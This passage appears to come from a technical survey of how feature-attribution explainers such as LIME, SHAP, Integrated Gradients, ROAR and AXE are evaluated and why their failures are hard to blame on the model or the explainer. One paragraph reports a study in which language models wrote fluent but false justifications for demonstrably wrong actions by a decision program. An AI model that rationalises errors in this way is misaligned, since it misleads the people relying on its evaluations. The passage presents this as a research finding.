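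They then ran four explainers on images that contained the tag and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. A second task, identifying dog breeds, used the same design. Guided Backpropagation, the fourth explainer in the table, is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

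| Explainer | Hand X-rays: model relies on tag | Hand X-rays: model doesn't | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An explainer that could tell the two kinds of model apart would score high when the model relies on the tag and low when it doesn't. The gap between these scores was modest on the hand X-rays and almost zero on the dog photographs, where the plain gradient's heat maps resembled the ideal heat map slightly more when the model did *not* use the tag. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag that mattered, but also the most likely to highlight one that didn't.

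These figures are average similarities, not detection and false-alarm rates, so they can't replace the invented numbers in the formula. But a flag is informative only to the extent that faulty models are flagged more often than sound ones, and heat maps this similar suggest that the difference in flagging rates is small.

### Explanations that change

Instability raises the same question of blame. If two X-rays are nearly identical, it seems reasonable to expect nearly identical explanations, and a large difference looks like a defect in the explainer. Rahnama describes a measure of this kind, called *continuity*, which looks for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

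$$L(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(f, x) - E(f, \tilde{x}) \rVert}{\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert}$$

A high value can come from the model alone. Take a model with a single input and an S-shaped logistic curve of steepness 50:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50x}} \qquad\qquad f'(x) = 50\, f(x)\,\bigl(1 - f(x)\bigr)$$

With a steepness of 50, the output at $x = 0$ is 0.5 and the gradient is $50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5$. At $x = 0.1$ the output is 0.993 and the gradient has fallen to 0.33, so the ratio in the continuity measure is about 122 for this pair of inputs. With a steepness of 1, the gradient falls only from 0.250 to 0.249 between the same two points, and the ratio is about 0.006. The explainer returns the exact derivative in both cases, but it looks some 20,000 times less stable on the first model because that model is steeper. An explainer that returned 12.5 at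 both points on the first model would look perfectly stable, but it would be wrong at the second point.

Rahnama makes the same point with an input close to the border between two classes, and says that the model is at fault, but it isn't always. If a model predicts whether someone can draw a state pension, its prediction should change abruptly at pension age, and a faithful explanation should change with it.

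LIME, by contrast, can give different explanations for the same model and input. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on a single prediction. Each run generated 1,000 altered copies of the input and picked the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. The model, the input and LIME's settings never changed, so the variation came from the random copies and the way LIME selects features.

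Zhou and colleagues propose generating more copies until the selection is stable. Each time LIME is about to select a feature, their version tests whether its lead over the runner-up would survive a new random sample. If the test gives a p-value $p$ above the chosen threshold $\alpha$, it increases the number of copies from $n$ to roughly

$$n' = n \left( \frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p} \right)^2$$

where $Z_\alpha$ and $Z_p$ are the corresponding points on the normal distribution. With 1,000 copies, a p-value of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.05, this comes to about 3,800. The number can grow without limit if the model really does give two features equal weight near the input, so the researchers recommend a cap. In that case LIME's answer still flips at random, but the flipping reflects a tie in the model.

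Sampling more altered copies of the input brings LIME's explanation closer to the one it would give with unlimited sampling, but that explanation may still describe a curved model badly. That explanation also depends on the user's settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the number of copies and their distance from the input as a source of uncertainty separate from the random draw.

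In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this kind of chance variation before interpreting a change. The study used a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed, replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, and recorded how much the attribution for age changed. To measure chance variation, Patel also ran each explainer several times on the unaltered data. Across six ways of dividing up the ages, the change in attribution exceeded the explainer's own chance variation in all six for Kernel SHAP but in only two for LIME.

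In the other four cases, a researcher who skipped the repeat runs could have reported an effect no larger than LIME's own noise. There may still have been a small effect, because Patel used the same random draws before and after the change in age but different draws to measure the noise.

The Kernel SHAP result does not clearly show a fault in the explainer either. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, rounding the ages given to the frozen model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the rounded age, with the comparison group's ages rounded too. The attributions changed because the effective input changed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so someone who looked only at the classifications would have seen little reason for the explanations to change.

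### Reassuring explanations

A reassuring explanation, which colours the lung, is ambiguous in the same way as the alarming ones discussed so far. The classifier may rely on the lung, or it may rely on the tag and the explainer has missed it. The table sorts the 1,000 classifiers in the invented example, using the explainer with the 30% false-alarm rate.

| | Reassuring explanation | Alarming explanation |
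|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | 630 correct reassurances | 270 false alarms |
| **Faulty model** | 20 false reassurances | 80 correct alarms |

Only 20 of the 650 reassuring explanations (3%) are false, compared with 77% of the alarms. But a false alarm is likely to be discovered, because it gives someone a reason to examine the model. The 20 classifiers with false reassurances may go into use because nobody has a reason to look further.

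Researchers also tend to approve an explainer because its output matches what people think the model should use, which Mucsányi and colleagues call *confirmation bias*. One of their examples is the original Integrated Gradients paper, in which Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a translation network. They noted that the German "und" was mostly attributed to "and" and said that this made intuitive sense. It does, but the network might still have used something else. A reader who rejects every attribution that looks wrong also could never learn from a model that had found a pattern unknown to people.

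The 3% in the table assumes that the explainer catches 80% of the faulty models. For a fault that nobody has thought of, the catch rate could be far lower. If the explainer flagged the tag for 30% of all classifiers, faulty or not, then 70 of its 700 reassurances, or 10%, would be false. Since 10% of all classifiers are faulty, a reassurance would not make a classifier any less likely to be faulty.

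Adebayo and colleagues tested this situation by running the explainers on images without the tag, as an engineer who doesn't know that the tag matters might do. A heat map of such an image cannot highlight the tag. They concluded that the explainers could not reliably reveal a model's reliance on an unknown signal. In an accompanying study with 200 participants, those who had not been warned about such signals did not conclusively reject the faulty dog-breed model with any of the three types of explanation tested.

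*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, and finds a significant amount even when the signal isn't known in advance. The two findings are compatible. On the hand X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of the faulty and sound models had a weak similarity of 0.37, so the maps did differ. But an engineer without a sound model for comparison would still not know which features of a map indicated a fault.

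Explanations in fluent prose may be especially reassuring. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave language models 20 cases in which a decision-making program had taken a demonstrably wrong action. Under a prompt that the paper considers standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each produced a fluent justification in 16 cases, and Gemini did in 19. They presented the mistakes as caution about costs, for example, or as a way to smooth out demand. According to the paper, the failure is in evaluation, because the language model supplies a justification when the prompt invites one, without questioning the action. With so few cases, the differences between the language models mean little, and newer ones may behave differently.

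*LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes researchers having a similar experience with two ways of interpreting language models, one of them based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different tokens. Both methods looked plausible under standard evaluation tools, and the researchers saw the methods' assumptions fail only after adding control experiments.

Someone can also make an explanation falsely reassuring on purpose. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses *fairwashing*, in which an explanation presents a protected attribute such as race as unimportant even though it determined the prediction. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they run the model on altered inputs. A developer can build a lending model that discriminates between real applicants but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look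 artificial. The model's accuracy may not reveal the deception, since *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) found that explainers' output can be changed without any drop in the model's performance.

### Three ways to separate the causes

A single explanation is not enough to tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault, because the model, the explainer and the input all affect it. An investigator can learn more by changing one of the three while keeping the others the same, or by testing the explanation directly on the model.

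One way to tell the two faults apart is to keep the model fixed and vary the explainer. Rawal and colleagues applied four explainers to a neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient. In both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the patient's glucose level counted towards the diagnosis, but body mass index counted against it in SHAP and towards it in Integrated Gradients. Since the network and patient were the same, at least one of the results for body mass index must be wrong if both methods measure the same thing, but they often measure different things.

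Disagreement of this kind is a reason not to rely on either sign for body mass index, but it doesn't show which one is right. The model also contributes to the disagreement. Integrated Gradients and the interventional Shapley calculation give identical answers on a linear model with a shared baseline, so a gap between them partly reflects how strongly the network's output curves.

Agreement between explainers is also hard to interpret because they may make the same mistakes. In the invented example, one flag from the explainer with the 30% false-alarm rate meant a 23% chance that the classifier relied on the tag. If a second explainer had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a flag from both would raise the chance to 44%. If the two always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 23%. Explainers as similar as LIME and Kernel SHAP probably share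 many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

An easier version of this check is to run the same explainer again. If the results vary between runs, the explainer is adding noise, as in the breast cancer experiment. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients use no random sampling, so they give the same answer every time even when it is wrong, and identical results are therefore little evidence that an explanation is right.

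An investigator can **keep the explainer fixed and vary the model**, using models that are known to differ and checking whether the explanations differ too. The experiment with pasted tags did this. If an explainer highlights the tag equally for a model that uses it and one that doesn't, its highlighting is no evidence of whether a third model uses the tag.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, applied the idea to a wider range of faults, including mislabelled training examples and networks with partly reset weights. They found that one family of explainers, which modifies the backward pass through the network, did not respond to the weights in the higher layers, so its explanations could not reveal any fault in those layers.

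This is the only one of the three approaches that measures an explainer's error rates, but it measures them only on the models in the experiment. Integrated Gradients separated the two kinds of model by 0.21 on the hand X-rays and by 0.02 on the dog photographs, so an investigator who had tested it only on hands would have expected too much of it on dogs. A hospital's classifier may differ from the test models in more ways than the hand and dog models differ from each other. Researchers also plant only faults they have thought of, so the experiment doesn't test the explainer on faults they didn't anticipate.

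*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines an explanation as a hypothesis that should predict the model's output on new inputs, so it can be tested directly. In its example, a classifier seems to distinguish cows from camels but actually distinguishes meadows from deserts. Showing the classifier a cow in a desert would test that explanation. The statement "The model is a perfect survival predictor because famous pathologist X developed it" can't be tested this way because it makes no claim about how the model works.

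*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that an interpretation can support debugging only if some result could disprove it. It draws on earlier criticism that heat maps often aid intuition without making a definite claim. The coloured X-ray therefore has to be turned into a testable claim, such as "Adding this tag to the X-ray of a healthy patient will make the classifier report pneumonia."

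Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this form to establish which of their models relied on the tag. They took images without the tag that the model had not assigned to the tag's class $j$, added the tag, and counted how many moved to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x + \text{tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

One study scored how often adding a signal to images changed a model's prediction. It treated a model as reliant on the signal if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class tested. If a hospital pasted its tag onto 200 X-rays that a classifier had called healthy, and the classifier then called 180 of them pneumonia, the score would be 0.9. The model would be at fault whatever the explainer's error rate. If the classifier called only 10 of them pneumonia, the score would be 0.05, and the explainer would more likely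 be at fault. Even then, the tag might have affected the prediction for the one X-ray being explained, because the score is an average over many images.

A radiologist who has seen only reassuring explanations has no particular reason to suspect the model and try pasting in a tag. But the radiologist can test a reassuring explanation too. If the colours highlight a shadow in the lung, removing the shadow should lower the score.

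Direct tests rule out the explainer as a cause of the result, but editing the input could itself be the cause. This hardly mattered in the experiment with hand X-rays, because the researchers had also pasted the tags into the training images. But the hospital's tag is a metal object that was in place when the X-ray was taken, and a digital copy might have sharp edges unlike anything in the classifier's training images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee controlled for the effect of editing by swapping random patches on COVID-19 X-rays. If this had changed the predictions as much as swapping the side markers did, the markers would not have been the cause.

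## Tests that remove the features an explanation names

The most common automatic way to score an explainer is a *perturbation test*, which alters the features an explanation names and records how the model's output changes. In its basic form, the *deletion test*, it works as follows:

1. The explainer gives every feature of the input an attribution.
2. The tester ranks the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
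3. The tester replaces the top feature with a neutral value, such as plain grey, and runs the model again.
4. The tester continues down the ranking, leaving the earlier features removed, and records the output each time.

The score is the average fall in the output. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its top $k$ features, and the tester stops after $K$ of them, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

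In the X-ray example, if an explainer ranks the tag above the shadow, removing them in that order lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. The falls from the original output are 0.6 and 0.8, so $D$ is 0.7. If an explainer ranks the shadow first, the output drops to 0.6 and then to 0.1, and $D$ is 0.55. The first ranking scores higher, and it is the right one for this model.

The *insertion test* starts from a blank image and restores the features in order of rank. A faster rise in the model's output counts as a better result. Other versions remove random sets of features and check whether sets with larger attributions cause larger changes. These tests take little compute because they only require running the model again. All of them rest on the assumption that the change in output measures how much the model relied on the altered features.

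### Features that can replace each other

Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia (an output of 1) if an X-ray has either the hospital's tag or the hospital's style of side marker, and this X-ray has both. The Shapley calculation correctly gives each half the credit. But removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is still there. A test that removes only the top feature therefore finds no drop in the output, and gives the correct attribution the same score as one that names an irrelevant rib.

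Removing more features helps only partly. Removing the tag, then the marker, then the rib produces cumulative falls of 0, 1 and 1, while the order rib, tag, marker produces 0, 0 and 1. But the order tag, rib, marker also produces 0, 0 and 1, so an explanation that puts the tag first can still score no better than one that puts the rib first. The insertion test does better here, since restoring the tag alone brings the output to 1. It is weaker with a classifier that requires both marks, because restoring only one leaves the output unchanged.

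Rahnama's photograph of a bird, which the network still recognised without the bird's body, may be a case of this kind. If the head and legs were enough by themselves, neither LIME nor the network made a mistake, and the tester was wrong to infer that the body hadn't mattered.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the output can also fall merely because an image with grey holes is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the model's training data.

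Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

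A deletion test on the original network would have counted that collapse as evidence that the removed pixels were important, even though they were chosen at random. Comparing every explainer with a random ranking corrects for only part of this problem, because one solid grey block and thousands of scattered grey dots may be unfamiliar to the network to different degrees.

The choice of replacement value also matters, and is harder when a model takes several kinds of input. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a document's text, layout and image together. To find the replacements that would disturb the models least, it tried combinations of candidates for each kind of input and measured performance after replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random. But a replacement that disturbs the model little may differ from the explainer's baseline,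 in which case the test and the explanation compare the original input with different things.

### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered images familiar. Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), has these steps:

1. Run the explainer on every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
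3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and repeat this five times to average out chance.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall counts as a better explainer.

The ROAR study tested 18 explainers and variants on three collections of photographs. Its controls were a random ranking and an edge-detecting filter, neither of which depends on the network. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

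To show why retraining was necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label:

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i \eta + \text{a little further noise}$$

The label depends only on whether the signal $z$ is positive. Four of the 16 features carry this signal, and the weight $a_i$ is zero for the other twelve. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16. The experiment removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

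However, the twelve features are suppressor variables. A linear model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four, much as the classifier in the earlier example used a blank corner to cancel the exposure of the X-ray. Replacing the twelve features with an average value upsets this cancellation, and the fall in accuracy then reflects something the original model really does. The ranking is therefore not necessarily the worst possible one for that model, even though it is for the data.

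### Is it still the same model?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they explained. Suppose a classifier relies on the tag, and an explainer correctly names the tag on every X-ray. ROAR paints out all the tags and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the side markers instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the explainer scores badly even though it was right about the original classifier.

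Hooker and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that only the absence of a fall is ambiguous. They recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last of a set of interchangeable features is removed. This works if the explainer ranks all of those features highly, but a faithful explainer need not rank the markers highly if the classifier ignores them.

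ROAR also measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction, so it answers a broader question than most explanations do, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores. It also finds that simple processing unrelated to the model often improves the scores, through a bias connected with blurriness. One plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a whole patch destroys more of it than removing scattered pixels. The images in Hooker and colleagues' study are consistent with this, because the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed pixels spread over the picture.

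*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason for the poor results, the *Sign issue*. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive attributions first, so strongly negative features, which can be highly informative, stay in the image.

For example, say a network chooses between two birds of prey, a kite and an eagle, and turns their scores into probabilities with softmax. Without the wings, a photograph of a kite scores 2 for kite and 0 for eagle, which gives kite a probability of 0.88. The wings add 1 to the kite score and 2 to the eagle score, so the probability of kite falls to 0.73. The wings therefore get a negative attribution for "kite", even though they raise its score. In photographs of eagles, they get a positive attribution for "eagle". ROAR then tends to remove the wings from the eagles and leave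 them on the kites, so a retrained network can learn that wings indicate a kite.

Cai and colleagues found that ranking features by the size of their attributions, regardless of sign, corrected this in an example with Integrated Gradients. Accuracy after retraining was then 6% lower than with random removal. Similarly, Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the attributions, which also discards the sign, made the basic explainers slightly better than random. But squaring alone did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, so the sign can't be the whole explanation.

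### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues' main proposal is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. If the explainer is good, the model should stay accurate. This avoids penalising an explainer for omitting features that the data contain but the model never used. They also briefly adjust the original network instead of fully retraining it. In the most restricted version, KAFT-C, only the last layer changes, so the layers that extract features from the image remain those of the explained model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is 100 times faster than full retraining.

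The evaluation combined KAFT-C with a version that removes the features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, which is larger for a better explainer. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path from baseline to input.

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
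|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | – |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | – |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | – |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to perform best because of its theoretical foundations, and they treat the fact that it did so on the first three networks as a sign that the new tests work. This is somewhat circular, since a test chosen because its results agree with the theory can't then confirm the theory. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because the tests replaced removed pixels with the same baseline it uses. Hooker and colleagues had tried a keep-and-retrain test and rejected it because it barely distinguished between the explainers.

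The collapse on SwinT, which has a different architecture, is more informative. Cai and colleagues blame the explainer, and one of the two causes they suggest is that effects can cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the two features are equal at every step, so the gradient is always zero and both get an attribution of zero. Yet resetting either one alone to 0 would raise the output to 1. The evidence does favour their view here, because the smoothed version scored 30.05 on the same network under the same test. The test can evidently be used to identify a useful ranking of SwinT's features, and Integrated Gradients hadn't produced one.

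### How far the tests disagree

Because features can be removed in many ways, researchers have compared the tests with one another. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that faithfulness tests for tabular data disagree, so users who turn to them to settle a disagreement between explainers are left unsure which explanation is the most faithful.

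In a more detailed comparison from October 2026, Saifullah and colleagues ran 13 explainers on eight datasets and calculated how similarly the tests ranked the explainers. Five tests of faithfulness correlated strongly with one another. A sixth correlated with them at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two more, Infidelity and Monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest, and the researchers consider them unreliable.

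A test that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong, however. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) warns that selecting tests with similar mechanisms can bias the result, and most of these tests replace features and record how the output changes. Occlusion, the explainer ranked most faithful in *DocXEval*, works in a similar way, by covering parts of the input and recording the change in output. This similarity may partly explain its high ranking.

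Measures of faithfulness can agree even less on explanations written in prose. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such measures to explanations that four language models wrote for commonsense questions. The measures gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% depending on the model. In about two thirds of the conflicts, the same measure gave the more favorable verdict.

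*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes to score the tests themselves. The *diagnosticity* of a test $F$ is the probability that it ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Random guessing would score 0.5. The formula requires pairs of explanations whose correct ranking is known. An easy choice is to pair a real explanation with a random one, but a test could rank that pair correctly and still fail to distinguish between two good explainers.

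### AXE: a test without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues argue that perturbation tests are biased in favour of particular explainers. Take a test that checks how well an attribution $I$ predicts the model's outputs on altered copies $n$ of the input. The attribution with the best possible score is

$$I'(x) = \arg\min_{I} \sum_{n} \bigl(f(n) - f(x) - I \cdot (n - x)\bigr)^2$$

An explainer that computes $I'$ scores best by definition. If the copies come from random noise around the input, that explainer is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient, and with another choice of copies and weights it becomes SHAP. The argument is less direct for a deletion test, which uses only the ranking, but the tester still has to choose how to alter the input.

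Their alternative, *AXE*, rests on three principles:

- **Local contextualization.** A score should not always favour the same explanation for every input. Comparing each explanation with a linear model's fixed weights breaks this rule.
- **Model relativism.** A score should not always favour the same explanation for every model. Comparison with a radiologist's outline breaks this one, since the outline stays the same whichever model is in use.
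- **On-manifold evaluation.** A score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike real data. Perturbation tests break this one.

AXE measures how well the features an explanation names can recover the model's output from other real cases:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, whatever their sign.
2. Find the $k$ cases in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
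3. Look up the model's outputs for these neighbours and take the majority.
4. Check whether it matches the model's output for the original input.

An explainer's score is the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the model's output. The score doesn't use the correct labels, because the aim is to predict the model's output, not the disease.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. The data form four clusters, around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the input (2, 2), neighbours chosen by $x_1$ all have an output of 1, so an explanation that names $x_1$ scores about 1. Neighbours chosen by $x_2$ are split evenly between the two outputs, so an explanation that names $x_2$ scores about 0.5. A perturbation test that adds a little noise to the named feature gives both explanations a score of zero, because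 a small change in $x_1$ doesn't make it negative. Larger changes give the two explanations different scores but often produce inputs outside the clusters.

AXE also scores the "or" example correctly. The classifier predicts pneumonia for every real X-ray with the tag, so an explanation that names the tag gets the highest possible score.

For the diabetes patient whose explanations disagreed, AXE used four features and five neighbours and scored SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. AXE ignores signs, so SHAP would still have scored 1.0 if all its signs had been reversed. The scores therefore don't settle whether body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis.

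Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with eight older measures on four datasets about credit, crime and income. As a check, they included an explainer that returns random numbers. It ranked particularly well on two perturbation measures, *PGI* and *PGU*. PGI is the change in output when the tester disturbs the important features. PGU is the change when the tester disturbs the unimportant ones, and a small change is considered good.

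### Explanations that hide a bias

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on fairwashing, using ten models that based their decisions on a protected attribute (gender for loans, race for criminal justice) but were built so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless decoy feature instead. The researchers wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute and others a decoy, and checked whether each measure gave the correct ones a higher average score.

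| Dataset | Models | AXE score, correct explanations | AXE score, decoys | AXE failures | PGI failures | PGU failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, repeat these results and conclude that AXE detects this kind of deception with a 100% success rate. The comparison was favourable to AXE. Each model's decisions followed a single attribute, so neighbours who shared it nearly always had the same output, and the correct explanation was among the candidates. An auditor who had only the decoy explanation would see a score of perhaps 0.74 and have no better score to compare it with.

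Even an uninformative decoy can get such a score. If a model gives 90% of applicants the same answer, neighbours chosen by an irrelevant feature will match its output more than 80% of the time. A faithful explanation of a complicated model could easily score lower, because a few features may not be enough to predict the model's output.

### Does AXE escape the blame problem?

AXE never alters an input, so a low score can't be caused by how the model handles grey holes. That rules out one of the three possible causes of a bad result, but AXE introduces others. The neighbours may be too few or too different from the input, or the model may combine features in a way that the top few don't capture. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia when an X-ray has exactly one of two marks, and each mark occurs independently in half the images. Neither mark alone helps predict the classifier's output, so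 an explanation that correctly names both scores about 0.5 when $n$ is 1.

A more serious weakness is that a misleading explanation can get a high score. Suppose every X-ray with the hospital's tag also has a dark border left by the same hospital's scanner. Classifier T uses only the tag, and classifier B uses only the border, but they give the same output for every X-ray in the dataset. AXE uses only the data, the outputs and the explanations, so it must give any explanation the same score for T as for B. An explainer that names the border for T therefore gets full marks, even though T doesn't use the border.

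This puts two of the principles in conflict. In the 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues restate model relativism to say that a score should favour different explanations for models that make similar predictions by different means. But T and B differ only on X-rays that have one mark without the other, and on-manifold evaluation rules those out as evidence. Rawal and colleagues make a narrower claim for AXE, that it can distinguish such models when their predictions differ.

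Real data contain many pairs of features that are correlated like the tag and the border, though less strongly. Where postcode closely tracks race, an explanation that names postcode could score almost as well as one that names race, even for a lending model that uses race directly. With AXE, it is therefore still hard to tell whether the model or the explainer is at fault, but the difficulty now comes from correlations among ordinary inputs rather than from the model's reaction to strange ones.

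A deletion test has the opposite strengths. Painting out the border leaves classifier T's output unchanged, which shows that the explanation is misleading, provided the painted image doesn't confuse the classifier. Using both tests gives an auditor some protection against the weaknesses of each. If an explanation gets a good AXE score but deleting the feature it names doesn't lower the model's output, the auditor can check whether that feature merely accompanies the one the model uses, or whether the model can use another feature instead.

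## Tests on models whose workings are known

Deletion tests and AXE both have to infer what a model relies on from its outputs. Experimenters can avoid part of that inference by using a *planted ground truth*, a cause of the model's behaviour that they know because they introduced it, such as a hospital tag pasted onto every X-ray of a sick patient. If an explainer then highlights the lung instead of the tag, the experimenters can blame the explainer, provided that the model uses the tag. The main difficulty is making sure that it does.

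### Synthetic data with a known rule

Generating data with a formula and training an ordinary model on it gives the weakest guarantee that the model's workings are known. Rahnama describes a benchmark made of clusters of points, in which random masks decide which features matter in each cluster. The benchmark labelled the horizontal feature as unimportant for one cluster, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours. An explainer that described the network correctly would therefore have scored worse.

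High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses all the relevant information. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the centre. They link this to the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many models are equally accurate but use different information.

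Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the synthetic data but avoid this problem, because their ground truth is the fall in the trained model's own output when they remove a component. Their images come from a collection of computer-generated birds, each assembled from six parts such as a beak and wings. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird isn't an off-distribution input. The study used three kinds of data:

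- **Silhouettes** of the birds, in black and white.
- **Time series**, which record the distance from the centre of a silhouette to each point along its outline.
- **Tables** of three numbers between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if $0.5\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6.

The table gives the average similarity between each explainer's attributions and the measured importances, where 1 is a perfect match. Four of the explainers have not been introduced yet. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the input with its activity for a baseline. RISE averages the model's scores over randomly masked copies of the input. LORE builds simple rules that hold near the input, and T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series.

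| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP (better of two versions) | – | 0.424 | – |

The gradient's score of 0.980 looks like a triumph, but it follows from how the researchers defined the truth for tables. They "removed" a feature by lowering it one step, which was 0.01. For such a small step,

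$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - 0.01 \text{ in feature } j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

so the ground truth is very nearly the gradient itself. Integrated Gradients, with its baseline of zero, describes the whole distance from zero to the input. Its 0.642 is a poor answer to a question about small steps, and no evidence that it misdescribed the model.

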